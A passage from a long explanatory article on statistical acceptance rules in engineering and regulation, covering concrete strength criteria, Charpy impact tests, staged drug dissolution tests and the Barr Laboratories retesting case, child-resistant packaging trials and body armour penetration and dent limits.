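|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4,402 | 4,199 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 4,670 | 4,665 | 1.0% |
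| 700 | 4,938 | 5,131 | 2.0% |
| 900 | 5,206 | 5,597 | 2.9% |

The two targets are equal at a standard deviation of 505 psi. Below that, the average requires the higher target, because a consistent producer rarely makes a batch weak enough to miss the floor. If this producer had only the floor to meet and aimed for 4,199 psi, about one average in eight would fall below 4,000 psi. Above that standard deviation, the floor requires the higher target. A producer with a standard deviation of 700 psi who aimed only to satisfy the average would have twice the intended share of tests fall below the floor, so the floor is needed to control the spread.

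The target rises by 1.34 psi for each additional psi of standard deviation below the crossing point, and by 2.33 psi above it. In an older guide to evaluating test results, ACI rated a standard deviation below 400 psi as excellent and one above 700 as poor. Moving from 400 to 700 psi raises the target from 4,536 to 5,131 psi, so a producer with poor control has to make concrete averaging about 600 psi stronger than a producer with excellent control to sell the same product.

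Producers also need a larger margin if they have little data. Under the guide, a producer with only 15 earlier tests multiplies the measured standard deviation by 1.16. A standard deviation of 500 psi becomes 580 psi, and the target rises from 4,670 to 4,851 psi.

Some of the scatter comes from the laboratory. In one of the guide's examples, the standard deviation is 277 psi from testing and 408 psi from differences between batches. Their squares add, so the overall standard deviation is 493 psi. Without testing error, this producer's target would be about 114 psi lower for the same concrete.

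### What an absolute minimum would cost

Under these formulas, a result below the specified strength is routine. At a target of *f*′c + 1.34*s*, about 9% of single tests fall below *f*′c. Klinger, Lobo and colleagues round this to 10% in *Expect Compressive Strength Test Results Less Than Specified Strength on Every Project* (2022). They expect seven to ten such results on a project with 10,000 cubic yards of concrete, and conclude that if there are none, the mix is stronger than it needs to be.

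They also estimate the cost of treating the specified strength as a true minimum. The producer would have to aim at least three standard deviations above it, which takes at least 50 pounds more cement per cubic yard. This could raise the price by up to about $15 per cubic yard, or about $150,000 for 10,000 cubic yards. The extra cement also increases the carbon footprint and can make cracking more likely.

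Even with the average three standard deviations above the minimum, 0.13% of tests still fall short. At ACI's minimum rate of one test per 150 cubic yards, a project of 100,000 cubic yards has 667 tests and a 59% chance of at least one low result. The older ACI guide calls an absolute minimum impractical for this reason and relies on the strength-reduction factors in structural design to cover limited shortfalls.

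This argument works for concrete because a designer can allow for some weak material in advance, but it would be much harder to apply to a car that hits a pedestrian.

### Three notched bars of steel

Steel buyers use a similar rule in the Charpy impact test, which measures how much energy a notched bar absorbs when a swinging pendulum breaks it. Steel that absorbs little energy can crack suddenly, especially in the cold. A laboratory usually breaks three specimens. Their average must reach the required energy, and only one specimen may fall below it, usually by no more than 30%.

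With a requirement of 27 joules, the floor is 18.9 joules. Results of 32, 30 and 20 pass, with an average of 27.3. Results of 45, 30 and 18 average 31 but fail because 18 is below the floor. Results of 40, 25 and 19 average 28 and all clear the floor, but they fail because two are below 27. The Charpy rule requires at least two of the three specimens to reach the required value, so that one very tough specimen cannot make up for two mediocre ones.

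Here too, the floor makes a steel with more scatter more likely to fail. Suppose one steel averages 32 joules with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 37 with a standard deviation of 10. Both averages are one standard deviation above the requirement, so if the energies follow a bell curve, both steels meet the average criterion 96% of the time. But the chance that at least one of three specimens falls below the floor is 1.3% for the first steel and 10% for the second, even though the second is tougher on average.

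### The European rule for concrete

European engineers specify a "characteristic strength", *f*<sub>ck</sub>. *Use of control charts in the production of concrete* (2012), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines this as the strength below which 5% of results are expected to fall. The mean must therefore be 1.64 standard deviations above it, and a European average has to exceed the specified strength by a margin, while an American average only has to reach it.

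Under CEN's current standard, *EN 206-2:2026* (2026), the mean of every three consecutive tests must be at least 4 N/mm² (580 psi) above *f*ck until a producer has 35 results. The producer can then switch to a rule for continuous production, which requires the mean of at least 15 results to be at least 1.48 standard deviations above *f*ck. With a standard deviation of 500 psi and a characteristic strength of 4,000 psi, the minimum mean is 4,740 psi. To pass 99% of assessments with 15 results, the producer would have to aim for about 5,040 psi, compared with 4,670 psi under ACI 318. The comparison is rough because designers in Europe and North America use different definitions of strength and different safety factors.

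The table shows an odd effect of the fixed margin of 4 N/mm² in the rule for new producers. It gives the probability that one group of three tests meets the rule, for concrete that is exactly as good as it should be (5% of results below *f*ck) and for much worse concrete (20% below).

| Share of results below *f*ck | Standard deviation 3 N/mm² | Standard deviation 5 N/mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
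| 20% | 0.20 | 0.53 |

If two producers have the same share of low results, the less consistent one is more likely to pass, because it needs a higher average to keep that share at 5%, and a higher average clears a fixed margin more easily. A floor under single results, for which CEN's *EN 206-1:2026* (2026) has separate criteria, reduces this advantage. In the previous edition, the floor was 4 N/mm² below *f*ck. With 20% of results below *f*ck, a group of three tests would include at least one result below that floor 14% of the time for the less consistent producer and 4% of the time for the other. The floor's added effect is smaller than these percentages, because many of those groups would have failed on the average anyway. The continuous rule avoids the problem because its margin grows with the standard deviation.

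Bakeer and Jäger had criticised EN 206 for not providing operating characteristic curves. The 2026 edition reports one figure derived from such a curve, the "average outgoing quality", which is the share of results below *f*ck multiplied by the probability that the concrete passes. According to the standard, the continuous rule keeps this figure at or below 5% whatever the true quality. The standard gives no such limit for the new-producer rule. For that rule, the lower right-hand cell of the table gives 10.6% (0.20 × 0.53) when only the requirement on the average is applied.

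### The size of the job changes the odds

ACI's 1% applies to a single average or a single test, and a large project has many of both. If a producer with a standard deviation of 500 psi aims for an average of exactly 4,670 psi, there is about an even chance that at least one test in 70 will fall below the floor. A project using 10,000 cubic yards of concrete has roughly that many tests. The National Ready Mixed Concrete Association similarly expects properly designed concrete to miss the acceptance criteria about once in 100 tests (NRMCA, 2021).

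Overlapping averages add to the risk of a low average. ACI 318 averages tests 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, and so on, so 70 tests produce 68 averages instead of the 23 that separate groups would give. The chance of at least one low average is about 40%, compared with about 20% for separate groups. CEN's rule for new producers allows either kind of grouping, although its criteria were developed for separate groups. CEN acknowledges the effect of overlap in a note to the rule.

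The buyer has more to worry about on a small job, where poor concrete can easily pass. Suppose the concrete's true average is only 4,000 psi, so that half of all tests fall short, and the standard deviation is 500 psi. A pour of 450 cubic yards with three tests would meet both criteria with probability 0.43. Under the same wording, a large supply of good concrete can easily produce a failure.

Bakeer and Jäger were also concerned that the results of consecutive tests may be correlated. The factor 1.34 is based on independent tests. If each pair of the three tests has a correlation of 0.3, the average varies more than the formula allows for, and the chance of missing the criterion rises from 1% to 3.3%. ACI's committee on evaluating strength tests is revising its guide, and NRMCA reports that the new version will cover the statistical basis for designing mixes in more detail.

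### After a low result

The required response depends on which criterion the concrete missed. If an average of three tests is too low, the producer must take steps to raise the strength of later batches. If a single test is below the floor, the code requires an investigation of the concrete already in the building. NRMCA's *Acceptance Testing* makes the same distinction. A result between the floor and the specified strength requires no investigation, though Klinger and colleagues complain that laboratories often mark such results as "failed".

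An investigation usually begins with the test, because poor curing on site, rough handling or a badly prepared cylinder can lower the result. The laboratory may have a spare cylinder to crush at a later age. The engineer also checks whether the structure needs the full specified strength at that spot, since a wall with strength to spare may be safe with weaker concrete.

If low strength seems likely and calculations show that the structure is significantly less adequate, the code permits drilling cores from the concrete. ACI's *Low-strength cylinder test results* explains that the contractor must take three cores for each test below the floor. The concrete is structurally adequate if the cores average at least 85% of the specified strength and none is below 75%. For 4,000 psi concrete, these limits are 3,400 and 3,000 psi. This rule also combines an average with a floor, but its limits are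 lower and it applies to concrete that hardened in the structure instead of in a laboratory.

A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate further, but there are good reasons not to condemn a structure on it alone. Good concrete produces some failures by chance, concrete keeps gaining strength after 28 days, and the weak batch may not be in a critical place. But the procedure is lopsided, because nobody investigates a high result to see whether a testing error hid weak concrete, and a second test with lower limits gives bad concrete as well as good another chance to pass. Klinger and colleagues, several of whom work for contractors' and producers' associations, argue that testing errors make a result a lower bound on the true strength. That is plausible for most of the errors they list, but a low result can also be correct.

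Concrete can also narrowly fail the limits for cores. *Compressive strength of cores*, from the American Society of Concrete Contractors, describes 6,000 psi concrete whose three cores broke at 4,940, 4,970 and 5,370 psi. All were well above the 4,500 psi floor, but their average of 5,090 psi was 10 psi below the required 5,100, and the engineer rejected the concrete.

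## Medicines and child-resistant packaging: retests and staged tests

Drug makers test again after a poor result, much as a contractor can drill and test cores when concrete fails the cylinder test. Whether a retest is legitimate depends largely on when its procedure was decided. In a staged test, the standard specifies in advance how many more samples to take and how to count them. A laboratory that instead repeats a failed test until it passes can get almost any batch approved.

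### Six tablets, then twelve, then twenty-four

A tablet has to release its drug in the body to work. In the dissolution test in chapter 711 of the USP, a laboratory stirs tablets in liquid and measures how much of the drug has dissolved after a set time. The required amount, Q, is a percentage of the dose on the label. The chapter's acceptance table, which DrugFuture reproduces from an older edition, has three stages. The European medicines-quality body EDQM gives the same limits in numbers for a Q of 75%:

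| Stage | Tablets tested so far | Average | Single tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 6 | no requirement | each at least 80% |
| S2 | 12 | at least 75% | none below 60% |
| S3 | 24 | at least 75% | at most two below 60%, none below 50% |

If a batch meets the criteria of one stage, it passes and testing stops. Otherwise the laboratory goes on to the next stage, according to a reply to a reader in the journal Dissolution Technologies. A batch can formally fail only at the third stage. The second and third stages use average-with-floor rules like the one for concrete.

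If the first six tablets from a batch dissolve to 84, 79, 88, 81, 77 and 86%, the batch does not pass at the first stage because two tablets are below 80%, although the average is 82.5%. Suppose the next six give 72, 58, 80, 76, 83 and 70%. The average of all twelve is 77.8%, but the tablet at 58% is below the floor of 60%, so the laboratory tests twelve more. If these average 75.2% and only one is below 60%, at 59%, the average of all 24 is 76.5%, with two tablets below 60% and none below 50%. The batch passes, but it would have failed if a third tablet had been below 60%.

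The table below gives the probability of passing when single tablets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| True average of the batch | Passes at the first stage | Passes by the third stage |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | under 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 75% | under 0.001 | 0.62 |
| 77% | under 0.001 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.02 | over 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.87 | over 0.999 |

The first stage is very strict, but a batch that fails it only goes on to more testing. A maker who wants to release batches after testing six tablets needs a true average of about 90%, while one who is willing to test 24 needs only 77%. The extra stages slightly favour the maker. A batch whose true average is exactly 75% would pass a single test of its average half the time, but it passes the staged test 62% of the time because it can still pass at the third stage if its average is too low at the second.

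The minimums for individual tablets matter when dissolution varies more from tablet to tablet. If the true average is 80% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the batch passes about 96% of the time, and most failures occur because individual tablets dissolve too little.

A second version of the test is for laboratories that pool the liquid from several tablets before measuring it. It has limits only for the average, which must reach 85% after six tablets, 80% after 12 and 75% after 24 (again for a Q of 75%). Pooling hides any weak tablet, and the higher early limits partly make up for that.

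The chapter also allows one complete restart. Gelatin capsules can develop chemical cross-links that slow their release. If a capsule fails and there is evidence of cross-linking, the laboratory repeats the test from the first stage with enzymes in the liquid, as the standard prescribes, according to Dissolution Technologies' *Questions and Answers* (2024).

### Testing until a pass

Without such conditions, repeating a test turns any pass rule into an at-least-one rule. A batch with a 30% chance of passing each attempt has a 76% chance of passing at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.7⁴) and a 97% chance in ten.

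Repeating the dissolution test until a batch passes would also make it unreliable. A batch with a true average of 73% passes the full three-stage test only 9% of the time, but a laboratory that kept starting again with new tablets would have a better than even chance of getting a pass within eight attempts.

A staged test also gives a batch several chances, but the earlier results still count. In the example, the tablet that dissolved to 58% counted against the batch at the third stage. Because the number of stages is fixed, a statistician can calculate the overall chance of passing a bad batch in advance, as in the table above. The same is true of a retest rule with a fixed number of runs, such as the one carmakers asked NHTSA for. When a laboratory decides after each failure whether to try again, the error rate depends on how many times it is willing to retest.

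### *United States v. Barr Laboratories*

Barr Laboratories made generic drugs in New York and New Jersey. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticised its testing in 1989, 1991 and 1992, and the government sued in June 1992. Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey decided the case, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, in February 1993.

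For years, Barr had rejected failing results because retests passed, and had rarely investigated the cause. By the time of the trial, it had a more orderly procedure for chemical tests. If a check of the laboratory found no explanation for a failing result, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the average was within the limits. If the average was outside the limits, Barr took a new sample from the batch.

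The government argued that a batch must be rejected after a single failing result unless the laboratory could show that the result was wrong. Its expert would have applied this even to one bad tablet in a million tested. Wolin called that extreme. He reasoned that analysts make mistakes that nobody can trace afterwards, so a failing result should lead to an investigation before anyone rejects the batch.

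But he also rejected Barr's procedure. Two passes after a failure were too few. The right number of retests depended on the product's history and the other results for the batch. The firm had to set an end point for retesting in advance and reject the batch if the results were still unsatisfactory then. It could take a new sample only if the USP provided for one or there was evidence that the first sample didn't represent the batch.

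Wolin declined to set a fixed number of retests, but he came close in a footnote. He wrote that three passes in four tests or five in six can't overcome a failing result, "but possibly 7 of 8" can. He cited an inspector's testimony and gave no calculation, but a simple one fits. If a batch lies exactly on the limit and measurement errors are equally likely in either direction, each test has an even chance of passing. The batch would then get at least three passes in four tests 31% of the time, at least five in six 11% of the time, and at least seven in eight 3.5% of the time. With one failure allowed, eight is the smallest number of tests that brings this chance below the customary 5%.

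A longer series of retests also barely raises a bad batch's chance of release. If a batch passes 30% of single tests and two passing retests can cancel a first failure, its chance of release rises to 36%, ignoring Barr's extra condition on the average. If seven passing retests are required, the chance stays at 30%, because a bad batch almost never passes seven times in a row. A good batch that passes 99% of single tests has a better than 99.9% chance of release under either rule. Requiring more retests therefore adds some laboratory work for the maker of a good batch but very little risk of rejection.

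Wolin ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had done studies showing that its manufacturing processes were reliable. Another 15 could stay on sale while Barr did the same studies, provided it retested existing batches by the court's rules. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* reported that FDA then added parts of the ruling to its guide for inspecting drug laboratories. According to Pink Sheet, a later consent order required Barr to report failing results to FDA for two years after the agency approved each product's validation, unless Barr could clearly document a laboratory error.

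An article in BioPharm International calls the court's conclusions "peculiar" and blames them and FDA's response for turning a minor quality-control problem into a major one. But it also describes retesting lots until one result passes as the most significant abuse of statistics in the field, and the court's end point was meant to stop that practice.

### What an average can hide

Barr also made the mistake of averaging a failure with passes. With limits of 90 to 110% of the labelled dose, its procedure would release a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91, because their average is 90.3. If the instrument can't reliably distinguish 89 from 91, the two passes are no better evidence than the failure. An FDA inspector called it a "real gamble" to assume that the true value was 91.

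Averaging is legitimate when the results are repeated measurements of the same thing. If a laboratory dissolves a well-mixed powder and measures the solution three times, the differences come from the instrument, and the average is a better estimate than a single reading. But when the product itself varies, an average can hide the variation. Two tablets that contain 60% and 140% of the intended dose average 100%, though each gives the patient the wrong dose. Content uniformity tests are meant to detect this variation, so Wolin held that firms should never average the results of these tests to obtain a pass.

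Mixing samples has the same effect as averaging numbers. Barr took nine samples from different places in a drum of powder and combined them before testing. This gave a good estimate of the drum's overall strength but couldn't show whether one part was too weak and another too strong. The court told Barr to stop combining the samples.

FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a revision of its 2006 guidance on failing results, is not legally binding, but it is stricter than the court on several points. Under the guidance, firms should set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and not change it in response to the results. If an investigation finds no error in the first test, passing retests don't invalidate the original failing result, and the firm must report and consider every result.

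The guidance gives two sets of results that both average 90, which is within the limits. In the first set, 89, 90 and 91, the retests tend to confirm that the drug is weak. The second set, 80, 85 and 105, suggests that the measurements are unreliable. The firm should not judge the batch by its average in either case.

In a third example, a first result of 89.5 is followed by seven retests between 98.8 and 99.1. The investigation finds no laboratory error, normal production and good results in all other tests of the batch. FDA accepts that the firm might release this batch. As in the court's footnote, seven of eight tests passed, but the gap between the first result and the retests is more persuasive than the count. The first result is nearly 90 standard deviations below the other seven, measured by their own scatter, so ordinary variation can't explain it. Seven retests at 90.1 would give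 the same count but would be a reason to worry.

FDA permits averaging when the written method specifies it in advance. Two or three readings of the same prepared solution can count as one result if they agree closely enough, so a single low reading doesn't fail the batch. But when a method requires several complete assays and some results fall outside the limits, the agency advises firms to treat the average as a failure even if the average is within the limits.

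Under that advice, every assay must pass, not just the average, so the maker needs a larger margin above the lower limit. Suppose that limit is 90% of the labelled dose, each batch gets three assays, and the method has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A batch then needs a true strength of about 92.7% to pass 99% of the time, compared with 91.3% under the average rule. Most products should easily have this extra margin, since US rules require makers to formulate a batch to contain at least 100% of the labelled dose.

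### Fifty children at a time

The United States tests child-resistant packaging in stages, with children as the testers. The rules, in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, cover most prescription drugs and many household chemicals. Children aged 42 to 51 months, tested in pairs, get five minutes to open a package. An adult then shows them how it opens and says they may use their teeth, and they get another five minutes. At least 85% of the children must fail to open it in the first five minutes, and at least 80% in the full ten.

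The test starts with 50 children and, if the result is inconclusive, continues in groups of 50, up to 200. A package has to pass on both the number of children who open it in the first five minutes and the number who open it in the full ten minutes. Both counts include all the children tested so far.

| Children tested | First 5 minutes: pass | Continue | Fail | Full 10 minutes: pass | Continue | Fail |
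|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–3 | 4–10 | 11 or more | 0–5 | 6–14 | 15 or more |
| 100 | 4–10 | 11–18 | 19 or more | 6–15 | 16–24 | 25 or more |
| 150 | 11–18 | 19–25 | 26 or more | 16–25 | 26–34 | 35 or more |
| 200 | 19–30 | – | 31 or more | 26–40 | – | 41 or more |

If four of the first 50 children open a package within five minutes and nine within ten, neither count is conclusive. If the totals after 100 children are eight and fifteen, the package passes. After 200 children, the limits are 30 openings within five minutes (15%) and 40 within ten (20%).

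Until the 1990s, every test used 200 children. In Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), the agency responsible for the rules explained that smaller groups would simplify testing and shouldn't change the results. A calculation for the ten-minute limit alone supports this:

| Share of children who can open the package | Passes the staged test | Passes a fixed test of 200 | Average number of children in the staged test |
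|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 71 |
| 15% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 119 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 157 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 120 |

The staged test leads to almost the same decisions with far fewer children. It needs the fewest children for packages that are clearly good and the most for those close to the limit. The calculation assumes that children act independently, which is only roughly true because the two children in a pair may talk and watch each other. To limit other shared influences, the rules allow at most 20% of a group to come from one site and at most 30% to have the same tester.

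At least 90 of 100 adults aged 50 to 70 must also be able to open the package and close it properly. Manufacturers complained that a package would need a true success rate of about 95% to pass this test reliably. They were right, since a package with a 95% rate passes 99% of the time, but one with a rate of exactly 90% passes only 58% of the time. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1994) reports that the agency had proposed a staged test with up to 400 adults to make decisions about borderline packages more reliable. Many companies objected to the extra testing, and the agency kept the single group of 100. Testing in stages would have raised the number of adults above the existing 100, although it had cut the number of children below the existing 200.

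### Why one child in five may open the package

Child-resistant packaging can pass even if 20% of children open it, whereas one brake test allows no contact with a mannequin. The law allows this deliberately, defining special packaging as "significantly difficult" for children under five to open and adding that it doesn't have to keep out every such child.

The main reason is that the package protects children only if adults use it properly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission cited a survey of about 3,000 consumers in which 232 had replaced a child-resistant cap with an ordinary one, and 59% of them gave difficulty as the reason. Difficulty was also the reason given by 42% of the 313 who had left the cap off and 43% of the 389 who had moved the contents to another container. In a study of children who had swallowed medicines, 17% of the medicines had come in child-resistant packaging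 that was not properly secured at the time.

A stricter limit could therefore make children less safe. If no child could open a cap but 30% of households left it off, children who found the package would get into it 30% of the time. If 15% of children could open the cap but only 5% of households left it off, they would get into it about 19% of the time (5% plus 15% of the remaining 95%). These numbers are invented, and real caps may not involve such a steep trade-off, but they show why the child test can't be considered apart from the adult test.

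The 20% failure rate also differs from the rate of poisoning. To be poisoned at home, a child must find the package, open it and swallow enough of the contents, usually without the demonstration and ten minutes of encouragement given in the test. The children in the test are also older than the two-year-olds involved in almost half of poisonings. On the other hand, the test leaves out children of 52 to 59 months, the most capable group the law is meant to protect, and the Commission called the 20% failure rate "liberal". It estimated that hospital emergency rooms treated 130,000 children under five for actual or suspected poisoning in 1994, more than twenty years after the packaging law.

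For tablets in separate blisters, a test failure is any child who gets into enough units to seriously harm a 25-pound child, or into more than eight units, whichever number is lower. If one tablet could cause serious harm, a child who opens a single blister counts as a failure.

The 20% reflects differences between children more than chance on each attempt. A four-year-old who has learned to open a bottle will probably open it the next time too, so the cap offers little protection in that child's home. The maker can't know which homes these are, and the rule leaves it to parents to keep the bottle out of reach.

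## Body armour: how many plates may fail

The US Department of Defense can accept a new armour plate design even if bullets go through two of the 60 plates it tests. The plates are hard ceramic inserts for a soldier's vest, and a penetration can kill. The Army's earlier test allowed no such failures, but it used far fewer plates. A shot ruins the plate, so nobody can test the plates that soldiers will wear.

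The laboratory mounts a plate and the soft armour behind it on a block of modelling clay and fires at it. The National Academies' *Determining the Necessary Level of Precision for Body Armor Testing* notes that whether the bullet gets through is a fairly clear pass-or-fail result. If the armour stops the bullet, the impact still drives the back of the plate inwards and leaves a dent in the clay. The laboratory measures the dent's depth, which has a limit of 44 mm, as a guide to how badly the blow might injure the wearer.

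In the military test, a penetration counts as a failure only if the bullet or a fragment gets through both the plate and the soft armour and reaches the clay. A bullet that pierces the plate but lodges in the soft armour counts as a success.

### From 27 plates to 60

The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) describes the rules that the department replaced. The Army shot 27 plates. It used 12 to find the speed at which half of all bullets penetrate, and the other 15 for the pass-fail test: three against a bullet the plate was meant to stop, three against a more powerful one, and nine after exposure to different environmental conditions. A design failed if there was one catastrophic penetration or dent, or if lesser failures added up to too many points.

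The Council called this scoring rule ad hoc. Three stops in three shots show only that a plate stops at least 46% of such bullets, at 90% confidence. Pooling all 15 results raises the figure to 86%, but the tests didn't all use the same bullet.

US Special Operations Command (USSOCOM) tested between 146 and 480 plates, shooting at least 16 with each of four types of bullet. It wanted 80% confidence that plates would stop the first shot 90% of the time. Showing this takes at least 16 plates with no failures, since 0.9^16 is 0.185, just below the 0.2 that 80% confidence allows. After a failure, USSOCOM tested more plates, as a laboratory does in the next stage of a dissolution test, so a design could pass despite a penetration.

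A confidence level of 80% was common in defence testing. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) found that testers usually chose error levels by convention, or accepted higher ones because of tight budgets, and rarely weighed the risk of passing bad equipment against the risk of failing good equipment.

The department's Inspector General recommended a common standard in 2009. The Pentagon's testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), issued one in 2010, *Standardization of Hard Body Armor Testing*. It requires 60 plates in five sizes for each type of bullet. Six are tested untreated. Each of the other 54 first goes through one of nine treatments, such as a soak in jet fuel or salt water, extreme temperatures or a drop.

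Each plate takes two shots. The results must show, at 90% confidence, that the armour stops at least 90% of first shots and 70% of second shots. With 60 plates, this allows up to two penetrations on the first shot and 13 on the second. The Council recommended a less conservative formula for the confidence bound, but with 60 plates it gives the same limits.

An earlier draft required 80% on the second shot, which would have allowed only seven penetrations. DOT&E lowered the figure to 70% after talks with the Army and USSOCOM. The Council commended the three for seeking standards that existing designs could realistically meet. That is a reasonable aim for armour with a good record, but the 70% requirement therefore partly reflects what makers could already achieve.

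### Zero in 22 or two in 60

A test of 22 plates with no penetrations, 38 with one, or 52 with two supports the same claim of 90% reliability at 90% confidence as the 60-plate test. In each case, a design that stops only 90% of bullets passes at most one time in ten. The table also includes a 60-plate test with no failures allowed.

| Plates | Penetrations allowed | A design that stops 90% passes | A design that stops 98% fails | A design that stops 99% fails |
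|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 9.8% | 36% | 20% |
| 38 | 1 | 9.5% | 18% | 6% |
| 52 | 2 | 9.7% | 9% | 2% |
| 60 | 2 | 5.3% | 12% | 2% |
| 60 | 0 | 0.2% | 70% | 45% |

Testing 52 plates instead of 22 for each type of bullet cuts the risk of rejecting a 98% design from 36% to 9% and hardly changes the government's risk. The official test uses 60 plates, eight more than it needs to allow two penetrations. The extra eight nearly halve the government's risk and slightly raise the maker's. Allowing a third penetration would take 65 plates.

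The Council acknowledged that a test that allows some penetrations has a "perception issue". Some people had objected that no existing protocol allowed a penetration on the first shot. The Council replied that USSOCOM's did, and that a small sample with no penetrations doesn't show that every plate issued to soldiers will stop a bullet. A 22-plate test would also leave only about two plates for each environmental condition.

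Keeping 60 plates and allowing no penetrations would give soldiers much better assurance, but makers would find the test much harder to pass. To pass 95% of the time, a design would have to stop about 99.9% of first shots, compared with 98.6% under the two-penetration rule.

One compromise discussed with the Council's committee would allow no penetrations among the six untreated plates, at most one under any other condition, and still at most two overall. If all conditions are equally hard, this rule raises the chance of rejecting a 98% design from 12% to 21% but lowers the chance of accepting a 90% design only from 5.3% to 4.1%.

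The compromise is better than the official test at finding a specific weakness. Suppose a plate design fails only after a soak in salt water, when bullets penetrate it half the time. It has a 34% chance of passing the official test, because the six soaked plates may produce only one or two penetrations. Under the compromise, it has an 11% chance of passing.

Once a design has qualified, smaller tests check each production lot. The rule proposed in 2010 used 8 plates for the smallest lots the Council describes and 32 for the largest. For lots of 151 to 500 plates, the Council gives plates that stop 98% of bullets a 97.3% chance of passing the first-shot requirement. That figure matches a sample of 13 with one penetration allowed. A lot whose plates stop only 90% would pass such a test 62% of the time, so the lot test depends on the design already being good.

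### A limit for most of the dents

For dents, DOT&E uses a tolerance limit, which is a value that a stated share of all units should stay within, at a stated confidence. An upper tolerance limit is calculated as

mean + *k* × standard deviation,

where *k* depends on the share, the confidence and the number of measurements. The first-shot rule requires the limit for 90% of dents, at 90% confidence, to be no more than 44.0 mm. On the second shot, the limit covers 80% of dents.

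The US police standard of 2008, NIJ 0101.06, from the Office of Justice Programs, gives a *k* of 1.568 for 12 dents, to cover 80% of dents with 95% confidence. Suppose two designs produce these dents, in millimetres:

- Design A: 34, 35, 35, 36, 37, 37, 38, 39, 39, 40, 41, 45
- Design B: 31, 32, 33, 34, 36, 38, 40, 41, 42, 42, 43, 44

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 38.0 | 38.0 |
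| Upper 95% confidence bound on the average | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| Upper tolerance limit (80% of dents, 95% confidence) | 42.8 | 45.3 |
| Deepest dent | 45 | 44 |

The averages are the same, and the confidence bounds show only how far the true averages might lie above them. With thousands of measurements, those bounds would move very close to the averages, however many individual dents were too deep. A tolerance limit would stay above the average because it has to cover most of the individual dents.

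If every dent had to be within 44 mm, design A would fail because of one deep dent, and design B would pass. Under the tolerance limit, design A passes and design B fails. This is the better result because, if the dents follow a bell curve with the averages and standard deviations in these samples, about 2.5% of design A's dents would exceed 44 mm, compared with about 10% of design B's. Design B is inconsistent, and it was lucky that none of its dents in the test exceeded 44 mm.

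More measurements help a good design pass, as they do under an average rule. *k* falls from 1.568 for 12 dents to about 1.11 for 60. The military's stricter first-shot rule has a *k* of about 1.53 for 60 dents. A design with an average of 38 mm passes this rule if the standard deviation in the test is no more than about 3.9 mm.

The formula assumes that dent depths follow a bell curve. The Council found that this had not been shown for every combination of maker, design and bullet, and that some sets of results looked lopsided or cut off at one end. In those cases the tolerance limit could be too strict or too lenient.

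### The police standards

Both designs in the example pass NIJ 0101.06. The standard requires either every dent or the tolerance limit to be no more than 44 mm, and no single dent may exceed 50 mm. The National Institute of Justice's *Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor* (2023), the successor standard 0101.07, keeps this rule and states the limits to a tenth of a millimetre.

The published text of the new standard caps any single dent in hard armour at 50 mm, and allows a dent between 44 and 50 mm only if the tolerance limit is no more than 44.0 mm. Police Magazine had reported that the new standard would raise the dent limit from 44 to 50 mm, but the 2008 standard already contained both figures.

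Neither standard allows a single penetration by a valid shot. Under 0101.06, soft vests took 144 shots in this part of the test, half with each of two types of bullet. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, a vest could let through no more than about one bullet in 2,800. The National Institute of Justice says about 37% of the models submitted for certification have failed, though it doesn't say how many failed because of a penetration.

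The police and military rules also treat shots at the wrong speed differently. Both count a failure if the armour doesn't stop a bullet that flies too slowly. But if the armour stops a bullet that flies too fast, the police standards count a success, while DOT&E discards the shot. DOT&E's rule therefore makes armour look slightly worse than it is. The Council accepted this as a bias towards soldiers' safety, but said it might lead to heavier plates.

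### What 44 mm rests on

The 44 mm limit goes back to the Prather study, in which US Army researchers in the 1970s compared dents in clay with injuries to animals protected by soft armour. The National Research Council proposed ways to revise or replace the study's method. It also called for agreement on what counts as a dent failure and how such a failure relates to injury or death.

A tolerance limit can therefore show with 90% confidence that 90% of dents are within 44 mm, but not that 90% of soldiers would escape serious injury.

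The Council strongly suspected that clay 10 minutes out of the oven would dent differently from clay 40 minutes out. Nobody knew how much of the scatter in the dents came from the clay, so the test counted all of it as variation in the plates. If the plates and the clay each have a standard deviation of 3 mm, the combined standard deviation is 4.2 mm. With an average dent of 38 mm and 60 plates, the tolerance limit is then about 44.5 mm and the design fails. Without the clay's scatter, the limit would be 42.6 mm.

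### Weight against penetrations

Makers often guard against failing a test by building heavier plates. The National Research Council argued that this can harm soldiers too, because extra weight tires them, slows them down and may persuade some not to wear the armour. It supported the makers mainly for these reasons, and recommended that DOT&E check that the new protocol neither eliminated acceptable designs nor made plates heavier without good reason. Its earlier report, *Testing of Body Armor Materials for Use by the U.S. Army* (2010), had already advised comparing the protocol with USSOCOM's before formally adopting it.

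The services' main evidence was the combat record. The Army knew of no soldier killed by small-arms fire because the issued ceramic armour had failed, and USSOCOM reported no deaths from armour failure either. The Council noted that the Army's statement was carefully worded and that not all casualties came back with their armour, but still concluded that such failures must be quite rare.

This is good evidence against scrapping existing designs. It is weaker evidence about the penetration rate, because nobody counted how many plates had been hit by the bullets they were designed to stop. If 100 had been hit and all had held, the true penetration rate could still be about 3%. Plates must stop well over 90% of first shots to have a good chance of passing, which the Council found appropriate for soldiers' safety.

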